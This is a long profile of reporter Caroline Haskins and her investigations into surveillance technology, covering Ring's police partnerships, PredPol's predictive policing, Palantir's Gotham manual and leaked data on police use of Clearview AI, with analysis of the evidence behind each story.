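# Caroline Haskins's reporting on surveillance technology and AI companies

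## Who Caroline Haskins is and how she works

Caroline Haskins is an American technology reporter who investigates the tools that companies sell to police, immigration agencies and armed forces, and how those companies operate. She has broken news about Ring, the doorbell-camera company that Amazon bought in 2018; Palantir, whose software lets governments and businesses search and link large sets of records; and Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the web without consent and sells police a way to search them by face. As of September 2025, she was a staff writer at the technology magazine WIRED.

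Readers need some vocabulary to follow her stories. Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with a database of known images and returns likely matches. Because it matches faces by resemblance, it sometimes returns the wrong person, which is called a false positive.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that police can patrol there. Haskins uncovered police contracts with a company called PredPol. It claimed to make these forecasts for 500-by-500-foot areas of a city, according to Vice's *Cities Are Secretly Testing Predictive Policing Software*.

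A fusion center is a US intelligence office that pools data from local, state and federal agencies and some private organizations. A report written by one town's police can therefore reach officers elsewhere.

### Career

Haskins graduated from New York University. Her early employers include The Outline, an online magazine, and Motherboard, Vice's technology site, where she was a staff writer for a year, according to Roush (2021), in *Insider hires BuzzFeed’s Haskins to cover AI, surveillance tech*. At Motherboard she also covered subjects other than surveillance. Her Vice author page lists a round-up of the week's TikTok videos, a report on government buy-outs of flood-prone homes, and a piece on Airbnb's plan to send five volunteers to Antarctica, all from autumn 2019. The latest articles on the page are a three-part series on Ring, which ran from 3 to 6 December 2019.

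She moved to BuzzFeed News probably around the turn of 2020. *Ring*, an episode of the podcast What Next: TBD, described her as a technology reporter at BuzzFeed and put the number of Ring's police partners at more than 600, the same figure she had used in December. By July 2021 she was a senior technology reporter there. Insider, also known as Business Insider, then hired her to cover artificial intelligence and surveillance technology from New York, starting on 16 August 2021.

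Haskins was both research editor and senior tech reporter at Business Insider when she left, according to Talking Biz News' *Haskins departing Business Insider to freelance*. The notice is undated, but she had been freelancing for more than a year by March 2025, so she must have left by early 2024. As a freelancer she wrote for WIRED, The Guardian, Rolling Stone and The Intercept, mostly about how technology affects American politics, labor and culture.

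In December 2024, Omidyar Network (2024), a philanthropic organization concerned with the direction of digital technology, named Haskins a Reporter in Residence, along with Garrison Lovely, who writes about AI risk, and Tekendra Parmar, who had investigated Meta's content moderation in Ethiopia. Haskins chose to cover government surveillance, harms from consumer-grade technology, and the "network state", the idea that online communities can acquire territory and eventually win recognition as countries. The residency was to run for six months from January 2025 and provide a monthly stipend and travel costs. Omidyar Network has its own views on technology policy, which is relevant context for work from those months, but its terms left full editorial control with the reporters.

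WIRED then hired her as a business reporter, starting on 10 March 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Wired hires Haskins as a business reporter*). This was the third month of the residency, and it is unclear whether she finished it.

In June 2025, WNYC's *The Secretive Tech Company Working With the Trump Administration* (2025) introduced Haskins as a WIRED business reporter covering Silicon Valley, surveillance and labor. The podcast notes for Tech Won't Save Us' *Palantir is Thriving Under Trump w/ Caroline Haskins* (2025), dated 18 September, list her as a staff writer at WIRED. Some profile pages still list her as a freelancer, including The Intercept's *Caroline Haskins* and Omidyar Network's *Caroline Haskins*. Neither is dated, but the Omidyar profile repeats the biography from the December 2024 announcement, so it almost certainly predates the WIRED job.

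### Records, leaks, and contracts with insiders

A public records request is a legal demand that a government body release documents it holds, such as contracts, emails and manuals. Haskins has filed requests through MuckRock, a website where users can send, track and share them, so anyone can follow one from start to finish. On 19 July 2019 Haskins (2019), in *Oklahoma City, Ring*, asked that city's police for five groups of documents:

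- training material and presentations about Ring devices and Neighbors, the company's neighborhood-watch app
- contracts, non-disclosure agreements, usage policies and privacy assessments
- grant papers, audits and reports of misuse
- emails, texts and files that mentioned Ring or Neighbors
- messages between the police and Ring's representatives

Her lead was a post on the police department's own Twitter account. She then sought a wide range of records. That range matters because emails can reveal how officers used the product, what they doubted about it and what the company's salespeople promised them, while a contract contains only the terms the department accepted.

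Broad requests also take longer. Haskins asked for a reply within ten business days. The department first estimated 14 August, then 16 September, then 11 October, explaining that staff had to open every email and check it for privileged or unrelated material. The city says it completed the request on 3 January 2020, four weeks after her Ring series had ended, but Haskins then had to ask for the files again.

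When a reporter requests records from many cities, one slow response matters less. An earlier explainer on Ring drew on 1,800 pages of public records, according to Motherboard's *Caroline Haskins*. By the time of Vice's *‘FUCK CRIME’*, the second part of the December series, Motherboard had examined tens of thousands of pages from more than 90 cities. With records from that many cities, a reporter can distinguish a company's standard terms from a deal negotiated by one police chief, because the standard clauses appear repeatedly.

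Public records requests have limits. Motherboard had records from perhaps 15 percent of Ring's more than 600 police partnerships, all from places where officials had agreed to release something. Those records are good evidence of the company's usual practice but weaker evidence about any particular department outside that group. Agencies can also refuse requests. The FBI gave a Glomar response, in which an agency will neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. Public records laws apply only to public bodies, so a company's internal discussions come out this way only if someone at the company put them in a message to an official.

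Leaked material can fill that last gap. In the same article, Haskins used a presentation slide from a source that listed "facial recognition and re-ID" among the duties of Ring's Head of Cloud Research in 2018. Ring had told Motherboard that it did not have facial recognition. Haskins also cited job advertisements, Ukrainian newspaper coverage and an October 2018 version of the website of Ring's Ukraine office, which described crime-prevention systems based partly on face recognition. Together these make a strong case that Ring's staff were working on the technology. They do not establish that any customer's camera used it, so Ring's denial could still have been accurate about its products.

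A leaked dataset is stronger in one respect, because a reporter can count things in it. With usage data like the data behind her BuzzFeed News work on Clearview AI, she can identify customers that neither the company nor the police had disclosed. A log of searches usually doesn't include the reason for each search or what the officer did with the result. Readers also have to trust that the newsroom authenticated the file and that the source didn't leave out something important.

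Haskins based much of her later work on Palantir and other AI companies, for Business Insider and WIRED, on contracts and interviews with insiders. Contracts are strong evidence of prices, dates and obligations, but a poor guide to daily practice. The Ring records show how practice can differ from a company's policy. Two weeks after police in Peoria, Illinois, unveiled a registry of residents who own cameras, a Ring lawyer told city officials that the company would not subsidize cameras for one. "This is getting ridiculous," the city's lawyer wrote to a colleague. In West Hollywood, California, the city kept a list of the names and addresses of everyone who bought a discounted Ring camera.

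Current and former employees can explain what happens after a contract is signed, including which features customers use, what managers say about the contract, and who objected. But they see only part of a company, some have grievances, and anonymity makes both problems harder for readers to judge. Pairing their accounts with documents helps because a contract can confirm an insider's dates and product names. A contract does much less to confirm an account of a meeting or of staff morale, for which a second insider is more useful than any document.

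### Her own views

Haskins argues as well as reports in the Ring series, and she is plainly critical. She complained of "limited public debate" about whether police partnerships with Ring should exist at all. She wrote that unless lawmakers curbed or regulated the partnerships' growth, readers were seeing "just a minuscule version of this company's full potential." She was implicitly calling for regulation, though she did not say what the rules should be.

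Her main argument is about consent. In Vice's *How Ring Transmits Fear to American Suburbs*, the last part of the series, she wrote that "buying even one Ring camera is a fundamentally communal decision," because the camera also records neighbors, passers-by and delivery workers who had no say. The argument would apply to any manufacturer's camera, even if the company misused nothing and the police weren't involved. It also answers the common reply, which a Ring forum moderator made to her, that people who worry about privacy can simply not buy one.

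Her second argument is that people mostly see security footage in local crime news, so anyone who appears in such footage starts to look like a suspect, even a courier or a visitor at the wrong address. People of color face the greatest risk of this because local news over-represents crimes by them. She wrote that the Neighbors app, which she called a "digital gated community", makes the problem worse because three of its post categories concern suspicious, strange or unknown people. (She says there are five categories but lists six.) Her argument is plausible, and she supports it with the app's design and with posts about people who merely lingered near a house. She does not measure how often users post about innocent people, or how much more often those people are Black or Hispanic.

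Haskins wrote that there was no "substantial proof" that towns become safer when Ring arrives. She also doubted that more footage makes police more accountable, citing the deaths of Freddie Gray and Eric Garner, after which, she wrote, no officer faced criminal prosecution. She was wrong about Gray, because Baltimore prosecutors charged six officers and took several to trial, though none were convicted. Her broader point that video often fails to lead to punishment still holds.

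Haskins ends the essay with its most sweeping claim, that everyone who buys a Ring camera believes the cameras are "neutral, objective, or even benevolent", but that in a society so fearful "there's no such thing as a truly benevolent tool." Her own interviews give some reason to doubt the first part. One customer, who is disabled and walks slowly, told her he liked being able to ask visitors to wait, which implies no particular view of surveillance. The second part is a moral judgment that public records can't settle.

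Several of the sharpest lines in the series come from people Haskins interviewed. Evan Greer, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called Ring "incompatible with a functioning community" and argued that automation removes a useful natural limit on policing. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected to companies developing recognition software on footage of people who never agreed to it. The historian Sarah Igo connected doorbell cameras to older American fears of intrusion into the home. Haskins chose these sources and gave them space, and her own conclusions are close to theirs, but she did not endorse every claim they made.

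The same care applies to her broadcast appearances. The warning in the PredPol episode notes that the software could perpetuate bias in policing comes from Vice, and the description of Palantir's "growing influence" in government comes from the producers of Tech Won't Save Us.

Her own remarks on AI in the Ring series are narrower and more practical. She granted that recognition features could make a doorbell more useful, since a parent may not need an alert when a child comes home from school but would want one for a stranger. Part of what she called "concerning" was the human labor behind the product. Ring required the moderators in Ukraine who screened Neighbors posts to have good English but not to know American history or race relations, even though the app had a racial profiling problem. The series and the profiles and program notes about her contain no statement by Haskins on AI alignment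 (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on catastrophic risk from AI.

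## Public records on police software and doorbell cameras

### PredPol

In early February 2019, Haskins reported on PredPol in Vice's *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software*, using contracts, manuals, slide presentations and emails that Motherboard had requested from police. The records came from Atlanta, Tacoma in Washington, South Jordan in Utah, Haverhill in Massachusetts (the article puts it in Georgia), the University of California, Berkeley, and the Californian cities of Mountain View, Palo Alto, Modesto, Merced and Livermore. Prices ranged from $4,500 a year to $120,000 for Tacoma's three-year contract.

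Some of this information confirmed a list of likely customers that the website BoingBoing had published in October 2018. An anonymous researcher had inferred the list from PredPol's login pages. The records also showed that a department's denial can be unreliable. Los Angeles police told Motherboard that they had "no responsive documents", yet PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, named them as a customer happy to discuss the software.

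PredPol forecasts crime using only the type, place and time of each past crime. The company told Tacoma that it used three to ten years of this data. The software estimates the chance of a crime in each 500-by-500-foot square and marks the squares with the highest chances on a map. The method comes from earthquake research. An earthquake makes nearby aftershocks more likely for a while. Similarly, a burglary raises the estimate for that address and its neighbors, and the increase fades over time. A square's score is roughly its long-run average plus an amount for each recent crime nearby.

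Jeffrey Brantingham, PredPol's head of research, described this as a more precise form of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where recorded crime is highest. He stressed the software forecasts where and when crime will happen, not who will commit it, and argued that deterrence benefits even would-be offenders. The company's guide for police had also recommended "broken windows" policing, which holds that cracking down on petty offenses prevents serious ones. MacDonald told Motherboard that PredPol dropped that advice in about 2015, after studies found its effect on crime uncertain. He would not say how many customers the company had.

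### Predicting policing instead of crime

A week later, Haskins (2019) asked in *Academics Confirm Major Predictive Policing Algorithm is Fundamentally Flawed* whether the method could work at all. Kristian Lum, who had tested PredPol's published algorithm on data from Oakland, California, told her that in practice it did little more than compute a moving average. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, objected to the earthquake analogy. Seismographs pick up every earthquake, he said, but police learn of a crime only if someone reports it or an officer finds it. If software decides where officers go, it also influences which crimes enter the next batch of data. Vice quoted a line from a paper Venkatasubramanian co-wrote: predictive policing "is predicting future policing, not future crime."

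An invented example shows how this happens. Two areas, North and South, have equal crime. The police have ten patrols and, out of habit, send six to North and four to South. Each patrol records two crimes a week wherever it goes. At the end of each week, the software moves one patrol to the area with more recorded crime.

| Week | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South | North's share of all records so far |
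|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 65% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 70% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2 | 75% |

After four weeks, North appears to have three times as much crime as South. If the police instead divided patrols in proportion to past records, the split would stay at six to four indefinitely, and they would never learn that the areas have equal crime.

Reports from residents weaken the effect. If people in each area also reported ten crimes a week, North's share after four weeks under the first rule would be 62.5 percent instead of 75. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017), the paper Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, uses a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that reported crimes weaken the loop but can't remove it.

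They also found that adjusting the data before the software uses it can let the system learn the true crime rate. In the example, dividing each area's records by its number of patrols gives two crimes per patrol in both areas. Haskins was more pessimistic, writing that a learning system could not predict crime itself unless people reported every crime and police pursued all offenses equally.

She also described PredPol's data inaccurately. She wrote that the software averages past arrests and that Lum's study used arrests. PredPol's customers supplied crime reports, some from the public and some from officers. Lum explained in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that her Oakland data were crime reports too, and that she and her co-author had simplified the wording for a general audience. The difference matters because officers have much less control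 over who reports a burglary than over whom they arrest.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites Haskins's article for the point about seismographs, although the words are Venkatasubramanian's.

### What the actual predictions showed

In 2021 two news sites, The Markup and Gizmodo, used PredPol's predictions to check which neighborhoods its software picked, information that contracts and manuals could not provide. PredPol had left millions of these predictions on a server that required no password. The reporters kept only US agencies with at least six months of data, and only predictions from the dates when each agency used the software. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies. The reporters matched these predictions to census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

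In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted block groups had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a larger share of low-income households. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in under two years, though PredPol said the police there had received duplicates because they set up too many shifts. The overall pattern was weak. The median correlation between a block group's predictions and its Black population share was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend.

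MacDonald replied that the software had no data on race, and that some areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime, which would explain the disparity without biased patrols. But The Markup pointed to federal surveys in which White victims of violent crime were less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, so reports probably understate crime in whiter areas. Neither side had the evidence needed to settle the argument, a measure of crime in these neighborhoods that doesn't depend on who calls the police.

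PredPol's founders had seen the problem themselves in a 2018 study of Indianapolis, in which they and their colleagues estimated that the algorithm would have directed two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to White residents. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly, but it was less accurate. MacDonald said that the company rejected the change because it would reduce protection where people were most often victims. This is a fair reason except to the extent that the recorded concentration of crime reflects past patrols rather than actual crime.

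The feedback loop could have occurred in these cities only if officers followed the predictions. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only city whose police department supplied more than a few days of patrol data. Officers there visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The loop is therefore better established as a risk of the software's design than as something that happened in Plainfield.

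The forecasts there were also poor. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), co-published with WIRED, compared 23,631 of them with later crime reports and found fewer than 100 matches. The low match rate is less surprising because the forecasts covered small squares, and without a rate for squares chosen by experienced officers, it's hard to say how much worse the software was than they would have been. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, thought their training let them make similar predictions without the software.

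*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Both PredPol's method and ordinary hot-spot policing produced feedback loops. PredPol's method amplified bias faster but was fairer and more accurate on average, which gives Brantingham's comparison some support. Contrary to the usual account of who suffers, police concentrated mostly in White neighborhoods when the simulation used all crime records. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and the records, so a result from Oakland may not hold elsewhere.

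PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and in September 2023 WIRED reported that it would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had bought none of the crime-prediction code.

### Palantir's manual for police

In July 2019 Haskins published a user manual for Gotham, Palantir's product for police and government agencies. Motherboard had obtained the manual through a public records request. Vice's *Revealed* reported that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center that serves about 300 communities, used Gotham. Palantir, whose customers also include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, did not respond to her questions.

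The manual's 29 pages describe how an officer can get from a single detail to a person's movements and associates:

1. The officer enters a name, phone number, license plate or the dates of a case. The manual's sample suspect is "John Badguy Smith".
2. Gotham searches several agencies' databases at once and returns linked records of crimes, citations and arrests. For a vehicle, it also returns incidents and field interviews, in which officers stopped and questioned someone.
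3. The officer opens the person's entry. It can include addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, bank accounts, a Social Security number, and the height, weight and eye color on a driver's license.
4. To trace a car, the officer enters its plate, a reason for the search such as a case number, and an area on a map. Gotham returns photographs from automatic license plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, with the time and place of each.
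5. The officer charts the person's links to relatives and business associates, then can open their entries as well.

Marriage, birth and business records name other people, so the last step extends the investigation of one person to family and colleagues whom nobody suspects of anything.

Haskins wrote that all this gave police "nearly omniscient knowledge" of any suspect, which goes beyond what the manual shows. Gotham can find only what an agency has loaded into it or connected to it, and Haskins herself noted that police would need other sources for email and bank details. A plate reader records a car only when the car passes it, so the results are a set of sightings, not the "complete account" of someone's driving that she described. Many of the examples also use data from Los Angeles police and sheriffs, which makes it hard to tell what an officer in northern California could see.

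The manual can't show how many officers ran these searches, how often, or for what kinds of crime. Gotham prompted users to enter a reason before a plate search, but that is a safeguard only if someone checks the reasons, and the manual doesn't show whether anyone did. Search logs and audits would answer most of these questions.

### Ring's agreements with police

On 23 December 2018, Haskins asked police in Lakeland, Florida, for records about their work with Ring (*Ring, Amazon, Lakeland*, 2018). The department found more than 500 emails, asked for $240 to review them, and closed the request when she didn't answer. After she objected to the fee, a police spokesman refused to waive it but offered to search only for emails from Ring, and then sent files.

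The files included an agreement that Ring and the department had signed ten days before her request. According to Vice's *Amazon Requires Police to Shill Surveillance Cameras in Secret Agreement*, Ring gave the department 15 doorbell cameras and free use of its Law Enforcement Neighborhood Portal, an online map that let police ask camera owners for video. The police agreed to encourage residents to use the Neighbors app, to keep the terms confidential, and to issue only a joint press release. Each resulting download earned the department $10 toward more free cameras, so 13 downloads would pay for a $130 doorbell.

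Ring told Motherboard that the partnerships opened communication between residents and police and made neighborhoods safer. It also denied that departments had to assign officers to roles such as social media coordinator, although a Ring employee had told Lakeland that the company would "need" those positions filled. After publication, the department said it had returned all 15 cameras without distributing any, so the agreement, though good evidence of what Ring wanted from Lakeland, did not show what Ring received.

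Ring also sent police in Topeka, Kansas, a spreadsheet of 46 ready-made comments for replying to residents online, according to another Motherboard article, Vice's *Revealed*, which has the same short headline as the Palantir story. Some comments asked for video, and others promoted Ring's Neighbors app. One was less promotional than the story suggests, since it said that Neighbors worked with any brand of camera and advised residents to research what suited them. Topeka police said they had not used the file as a guide.

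Ring gave police in Maywood, New Jersey, scripted answers to likely questions, talking points, a fill-in-the-blank press release, and sample social media announcements. Motherboard found that the announcements posted on Facebook and Twitter matched Ring's text exactly. Ring said that departments could use its templates at their discretion.

Emails from Maywood and nearby Bloomfield showed that Ring coached police on how to request video. In May 2019 a Bloomfield detective complained to Ring that his requests were getting no response, and that the only video he had received came from someone he had asked in person. A Ring representative told him that departments active on social media and at community meetings had the best "opt in rate", Vice reported. Ring advised Maywood to post publicly on Neighbors with each request.

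Police did not need a warrant because they were asking camera owners to share video voluntarily. The advice to build relationships with residents was fairly ordinary. Chris Gilliard, a critic of Ring and a professor who studies discriminatory uses of data, said community activists might give police the same advice, but he objected to Amazon acting as an intermediary.

Ring's partnerships with police grew quickly. Vice's *Amazon Told Police It Has Partnered With 200 Law Enforcement Agencies* reported that a police chief in Waynesboro, Virginia, noted a figure of 200 partner agencies at a Ring webinar on 9 April 2019. *Amazon's Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces* (Kelleher, 2019) reported that Ring published its own count of 405 on 28 August. By December Ring had more than 600.

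### The case for the partnerships

Ring's main defense was that owners chose whether to share footage. A Ring spokesperson said in a statement carried by NDTV that owners could ignore a request or opt out of all future ones, and that police could not see who had declined. An officer in Edgewood, Washington, told colleagues that he didn't understand the controversy, since police already went door to door asking for security footage and the portal only made this faster. According to Vice, the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation contacted Ring after video from one of the company's cameras had helped police catch someone they were looking for.

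Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, replied that people find it hard to refuse the police, especially if they are young, alone or from a minority group. His point is strongest when an officer is at the door. The Bloomfield emails suggest that owners found an online request easy to ignore, so the portal is arguably less coercive than asking in person. It also let police ask far more people with almost no effort. A single arrest in Tennessee is weak evidence of how many crimes the footage helped solve.

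Police could still pursue video after an owner refused to share it. A police memo from Pomona, California, told officers to contact Ring if an owner was "uncooperative or unavailable" and ask it to preserve the video. Amazon told TechSpot (2019) that Ring would release customer information to the government only in response to a valid and binding legal demand. But Ring also made an exception for emergencies. By July 2022, it had given police video without the owner's permission 11 times that year, according to Fortune's *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent* (2022), a small number for a company with so many cameras.

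### Ring and the police since 2024

In January 2024 Ring announced that it was closing the tool that let police request video through Neighbors. Police could still obtain footage with a warrant or ask Ring for it in an emergency.

Ring's retreat lasted little more than a year. In 2025 it formed a partnership with Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras. The two companies had discussed a partnership in emails that Motherboard obtained in 2019. Through the new system, Community Requests, police use Axon's evidence software to ask Ring owners near an incident for video. Owners still choose whether to respond, and anything they share goes into the department's evidence system.

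In October 2025 Ring announced a similar arrangement with Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers to police. In February 2026 Ring aired a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that searches neighborhood cameras for lost dogs, and many viewers saw it as a way to track people. Days later the two companies canceled their plan, which had never launched. Ring said the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected, and that no customer's video had gone to Flock. Ring's partnership with Axon continued.

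## Leaked data on police use of Clearview AI

Haskins's stories on PredPol and Ring relied on documents that police departments held. Many officers used Clearview AI's facial recognition without a contract, so their departments often had no paperwork to release. At BuzzFeed News, Haskins and her colleagues worked instead from a leaked log of the company's users. The project's searchable table, *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, lists staff members Ryan Mac, Haskins, Brianna Sacks and Logan McDonald without specifying their roles, so the findings should be credited to the whole team.

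### How Clearview spread

In 2017, Hoan Ton-That, an app developer, and Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, founded the company that became Clearview. Its automated programs, called crawlers, search the public web for faces and copy each image along with other information, according to the UK Upper Tribunal's 2025 ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. By early 2020, Clearview claimed to have collected more than 3 billion images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites.

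An officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person to Clearview. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) explains that facial recognition software turns a face into a template, a mathematical description that an algorithm can compare with other templates. Clearview then returns the most similar photos, with links to the pages they came from, which often include a name. Police in Chicago told BuzzFeed News that they tried Clearview when a search of their own mugshots found nothing.

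Clearview offered individual officers free trials, most of them for 30 days with unlimited searches, and hoped they would then press their departments to buy the product. Office software companies often sell this way. Anyone with a police or government email address could apparently sign up. In a November 2019 email, Clearview promised police in Lakeland, Florida, whose department had also signed with Ring, "no strings attached" and installation in a minute. Clearview told officers to "run wild" and to test the software on friends and family. It began requiring a supervisor's approval only after March 2020, according to emails that BuzzFeed News obtained.

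The paid version was also cheap. Atlanta police bought three one-year licenses for $6,000. One rival had bid $42,000 and another $75,000 a year.

### Claims about solved crimes

The New York Times revealed Clearview's business in January 2020. Days later, BuzzFeed News compared the company's advertising with police accounts. Clearview had told officers across the country that its software identified a man who left rice cookers resembling bombs in a New York subway station. The New York Police Department (NYPD) said it had found him by searching its own arrest photos. Ton-That replied that several agencies had used Clearview on the case, and later said that an unnamed federal agency had.

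Clearview also took credit for identifying suspects in a Brooklyn bar assault and a subway groping. The NYPD denied both claims, and Ton-That said the company had sent its results to a tip line as a test. In the groping case, the founder of the Guardian Angels, a volunteer crime-prevention group, said his group had passed on the suspect's name after a tip from an acquaintance of the man. In the bar assault case, Clearview apparently advertised its product with a false positive. Its ad showed a "possible match" from an Argentine LinkedIn page, but the name on the page was different from that of the man who turned himself in.

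The NYPD said in 2020 that it had "no institutional relationship" with Clearview, but Gizmodo reported that documents later showed contracts, emails and meetings going back to 2018. This weakens the NYPD's denial in the subway bomb case, where little else contradicts Clearview's account. The other two denials have separate support.

### The leaked log

In February 2020 a source gave the team internal Clearview documents listing about 2,900 institutions, with their log-ins, searches and dates of last use. The reporters counted only institutions with at least one account and one search. There were 2,228 of these, in 27 countries, and they had run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 were companies, including Macy's, Walmart and Bank of America, although Ton-That had said the product was "strictly for law enforcement." Employees at ten fusion centers had also used it. Clearview later promised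 to cancel its private customers' accounts.

The larger study, published on 6 April 2021, concentrated on publicly funded bodies in the United States. It had three parts:

- a log of searches from 2018 to February 2020
- more than 140 public records requests, which produced tens of thousands of pages
- questions to every agency in the log about whether its employees had used Clearview

More than 7,000 people at 1,803 agencies had run almost 340,000 searches, an average of about 190 per agency, but use varied widely. The ten heaviest users that the team named, led by the NYPD with more than 11,000 searches, account for roughly a fifth of the total. The count of 1,803 also includes any agency where one person ran a single search.

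The agencies' replies were as follows.

| Reply | Agencies | Share of 1,803 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that employees had tested or used Clearview | 337 | 18.7% |
| Denied any use | 210 | 11.6% |
| Did not answer | 1,159 | 64.3% |
| Not in these three counts | 97 | 5.4% |

The last row probably consists of agencies that replied without saying yes or no. The FBI, for instance, declined to discuss its techniques. FlowingData's *Public agencies using facial recognition software without oversight* (2021) quotes an earlier version of the figures, with 335 confirmations and 1,161 agencies that did not respond, so two agencies evidently changed categories around the time of publication.

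For nearly two-thirds of the agencies, the log is the only evidence. Their failure to respond neither confirms use nor contradicts the log, since a small department may simply ignore a reporter's email. It is safest to say that 337 agencies confirmed use and that Clearview's data listed 1,466 more.

An agency's denial was weak evidence that nobody there had used Clearview. Sixty-nine agencies first denied use and then found that somebody had used it. If those 69 are among the 337 confirmations, 279 agencies denied use at some point and about a quarter of them were wrong. The true proportion could be higher, because some of the other 210 may not have checked thoroughly. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers couldn't sign up for such a service on their own, then discovered that a few had. Police in Tacoma, who had also bought PredPol, denied using Clearview before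 finding that one officer had run nearly 800 searches.

Because the source was anonymous, readers have to trust that the log is complete. Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches* pointed out that they can't check it themselves, since BuzzFeed News published its own table instead of the raw data. The team said it had authenticated the 2020 logs but didn't explain how. Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, complained of "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information", and the company admitted that week that an intruder had gained access to its customer list. In March 2021, Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data.

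Clearview's admission and the 337 confirmations make it very unlikely that the log was fabricated. Individual entries are less certain. The reporters found misspelled names and agencies listed in the wrong state, corrected what they could, and removed organizations they couldn't confirm existed. The sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, denied using Clearview, though the log showed more than 7,800 searches under its name.

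A search in the log could be a demonstration at a trade show, an officer looking up a colleague, or a real investigation. Public records provided some of the missing context. In Alameda, California, they showed an officer warning Schwartz that a paid contract faced "an uphill battle". The log showed that police there were still searching after the city banned facial recognition in December 2019. In another exchange, an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a counterpart in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports. The counterpart replied that the officer could keep it general and write "through the use of investigative techniques", wording that could leave a defendant unaware of the search and therefore unable to challenge it.

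### The accuracy test

In early 2020 a second anonymous source, who had access to Clearview's app, ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed News. The images included several computer-generated faces. For two of these faces, a woman and a girl of color, Clearview returned photos of real people. One was a girl in Brazil whose school had posted her picture on Instagram. Searches for computer-generated white faces produced no false matches.

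A generated face belongs to nobody, so any match to a real person is a false positive. The test therefore showed that Clearview could make such errors, and police have encountered them too. In Forest Park, Illinois, the software correctly identified a woman suspected of stealing an engagement ring, but also matched her image with three other Black people who had nothing to do with the theft.

Dividing two by 30 doesn't give an error rate, because only some of the images were computer-generated and the team didn't publish how many. The source also didn't choose the images at random from the kind of photos police use, which are often blurrier and usually show real people. A false positive rate for comparing two photos is different from the chance of a false match in a whole search. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, a search of 3 billion images would still return three false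 matches on average.

The racial difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose the source had used ten generated faces, five white and five of color, and the software erred on two at random. Both errors would fall on faces of color about 22 percent of the time (5/10 × 4/9). There was good reason to suspect a gap, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found in 2019 that many algorithms' accuracy varied by race. But it had also found a few with no detectable difference in false positives, so its general findings don't establish whether Clearview's accuracy varied by race.

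Clearview's own accuracy figures were no better supported. The company told Atlanta police that it found the right match 98.6 percent of the time on MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark, but the university had not validated the score. It also claimed that an expert panel had rated it 100 percent accurate across all demographic groups. Ton-That gave no details of the testing. He said that as a person of mixed race he cared greatly about avoiding bias, and that there had been "no reported wrongful arrests" involving Clearview.

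In late 2021 Clearview submitted its algorithm to NIST, which ranked it among the most accurate it had tested. This is much better evidence of accuracy than MegaFace or the 30 searches, although NIST used its own photo collections, not Clearview's billions of scraped images. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid, a Black man, for thefts in Louisiana. The New York Times reported that the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish had relied on a false Clearview match. That office had run nearly 4,200 Clearview searches by February 2020.

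Ton-That said Clearview had helped thousands of agencies with cases including child exploitation, fraud and murder, but gave BuzzFeed News no examples. ICE and police in two cities, however, said they had used Clearview in child abuse cases, and Canada's federal police credited it with helping to rescue two children. A lieutenant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, recalled no case in which it had been decisive, because crime-scene images were rarely good enough. Clearview probably works best where investigators have clear photographs, as they often do in online abuse cases.

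### Police outside the United States

Haskins and Mac's *Clearview AI Wants To Sell Its Facial Recognition Software To Authoritarian Regimes* reported in February 2020 on the company's plans to expand abroad. Ton-That responded that the company was focusing on the United States and Canada. In August 2021, the month Haskins started at Insider, BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* reported that 88 publicly funded or government-affiliated bodies in 24 countries outside the United States had run nearly 14,000 searches, about 4 percent of the American total. Canada had 41 of the 88 bodies.

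In Europe, Clearview spread partly through professional contacts. People from outside Europol, the EU's police agency, presented the software at a two-week meeting on child abuse cases in The Hague in October 2019, and some officers tried it after returning home. Finland's National Bureau of Investigation first denied using it, then confirmed nearly 120 searches.

### Consequences

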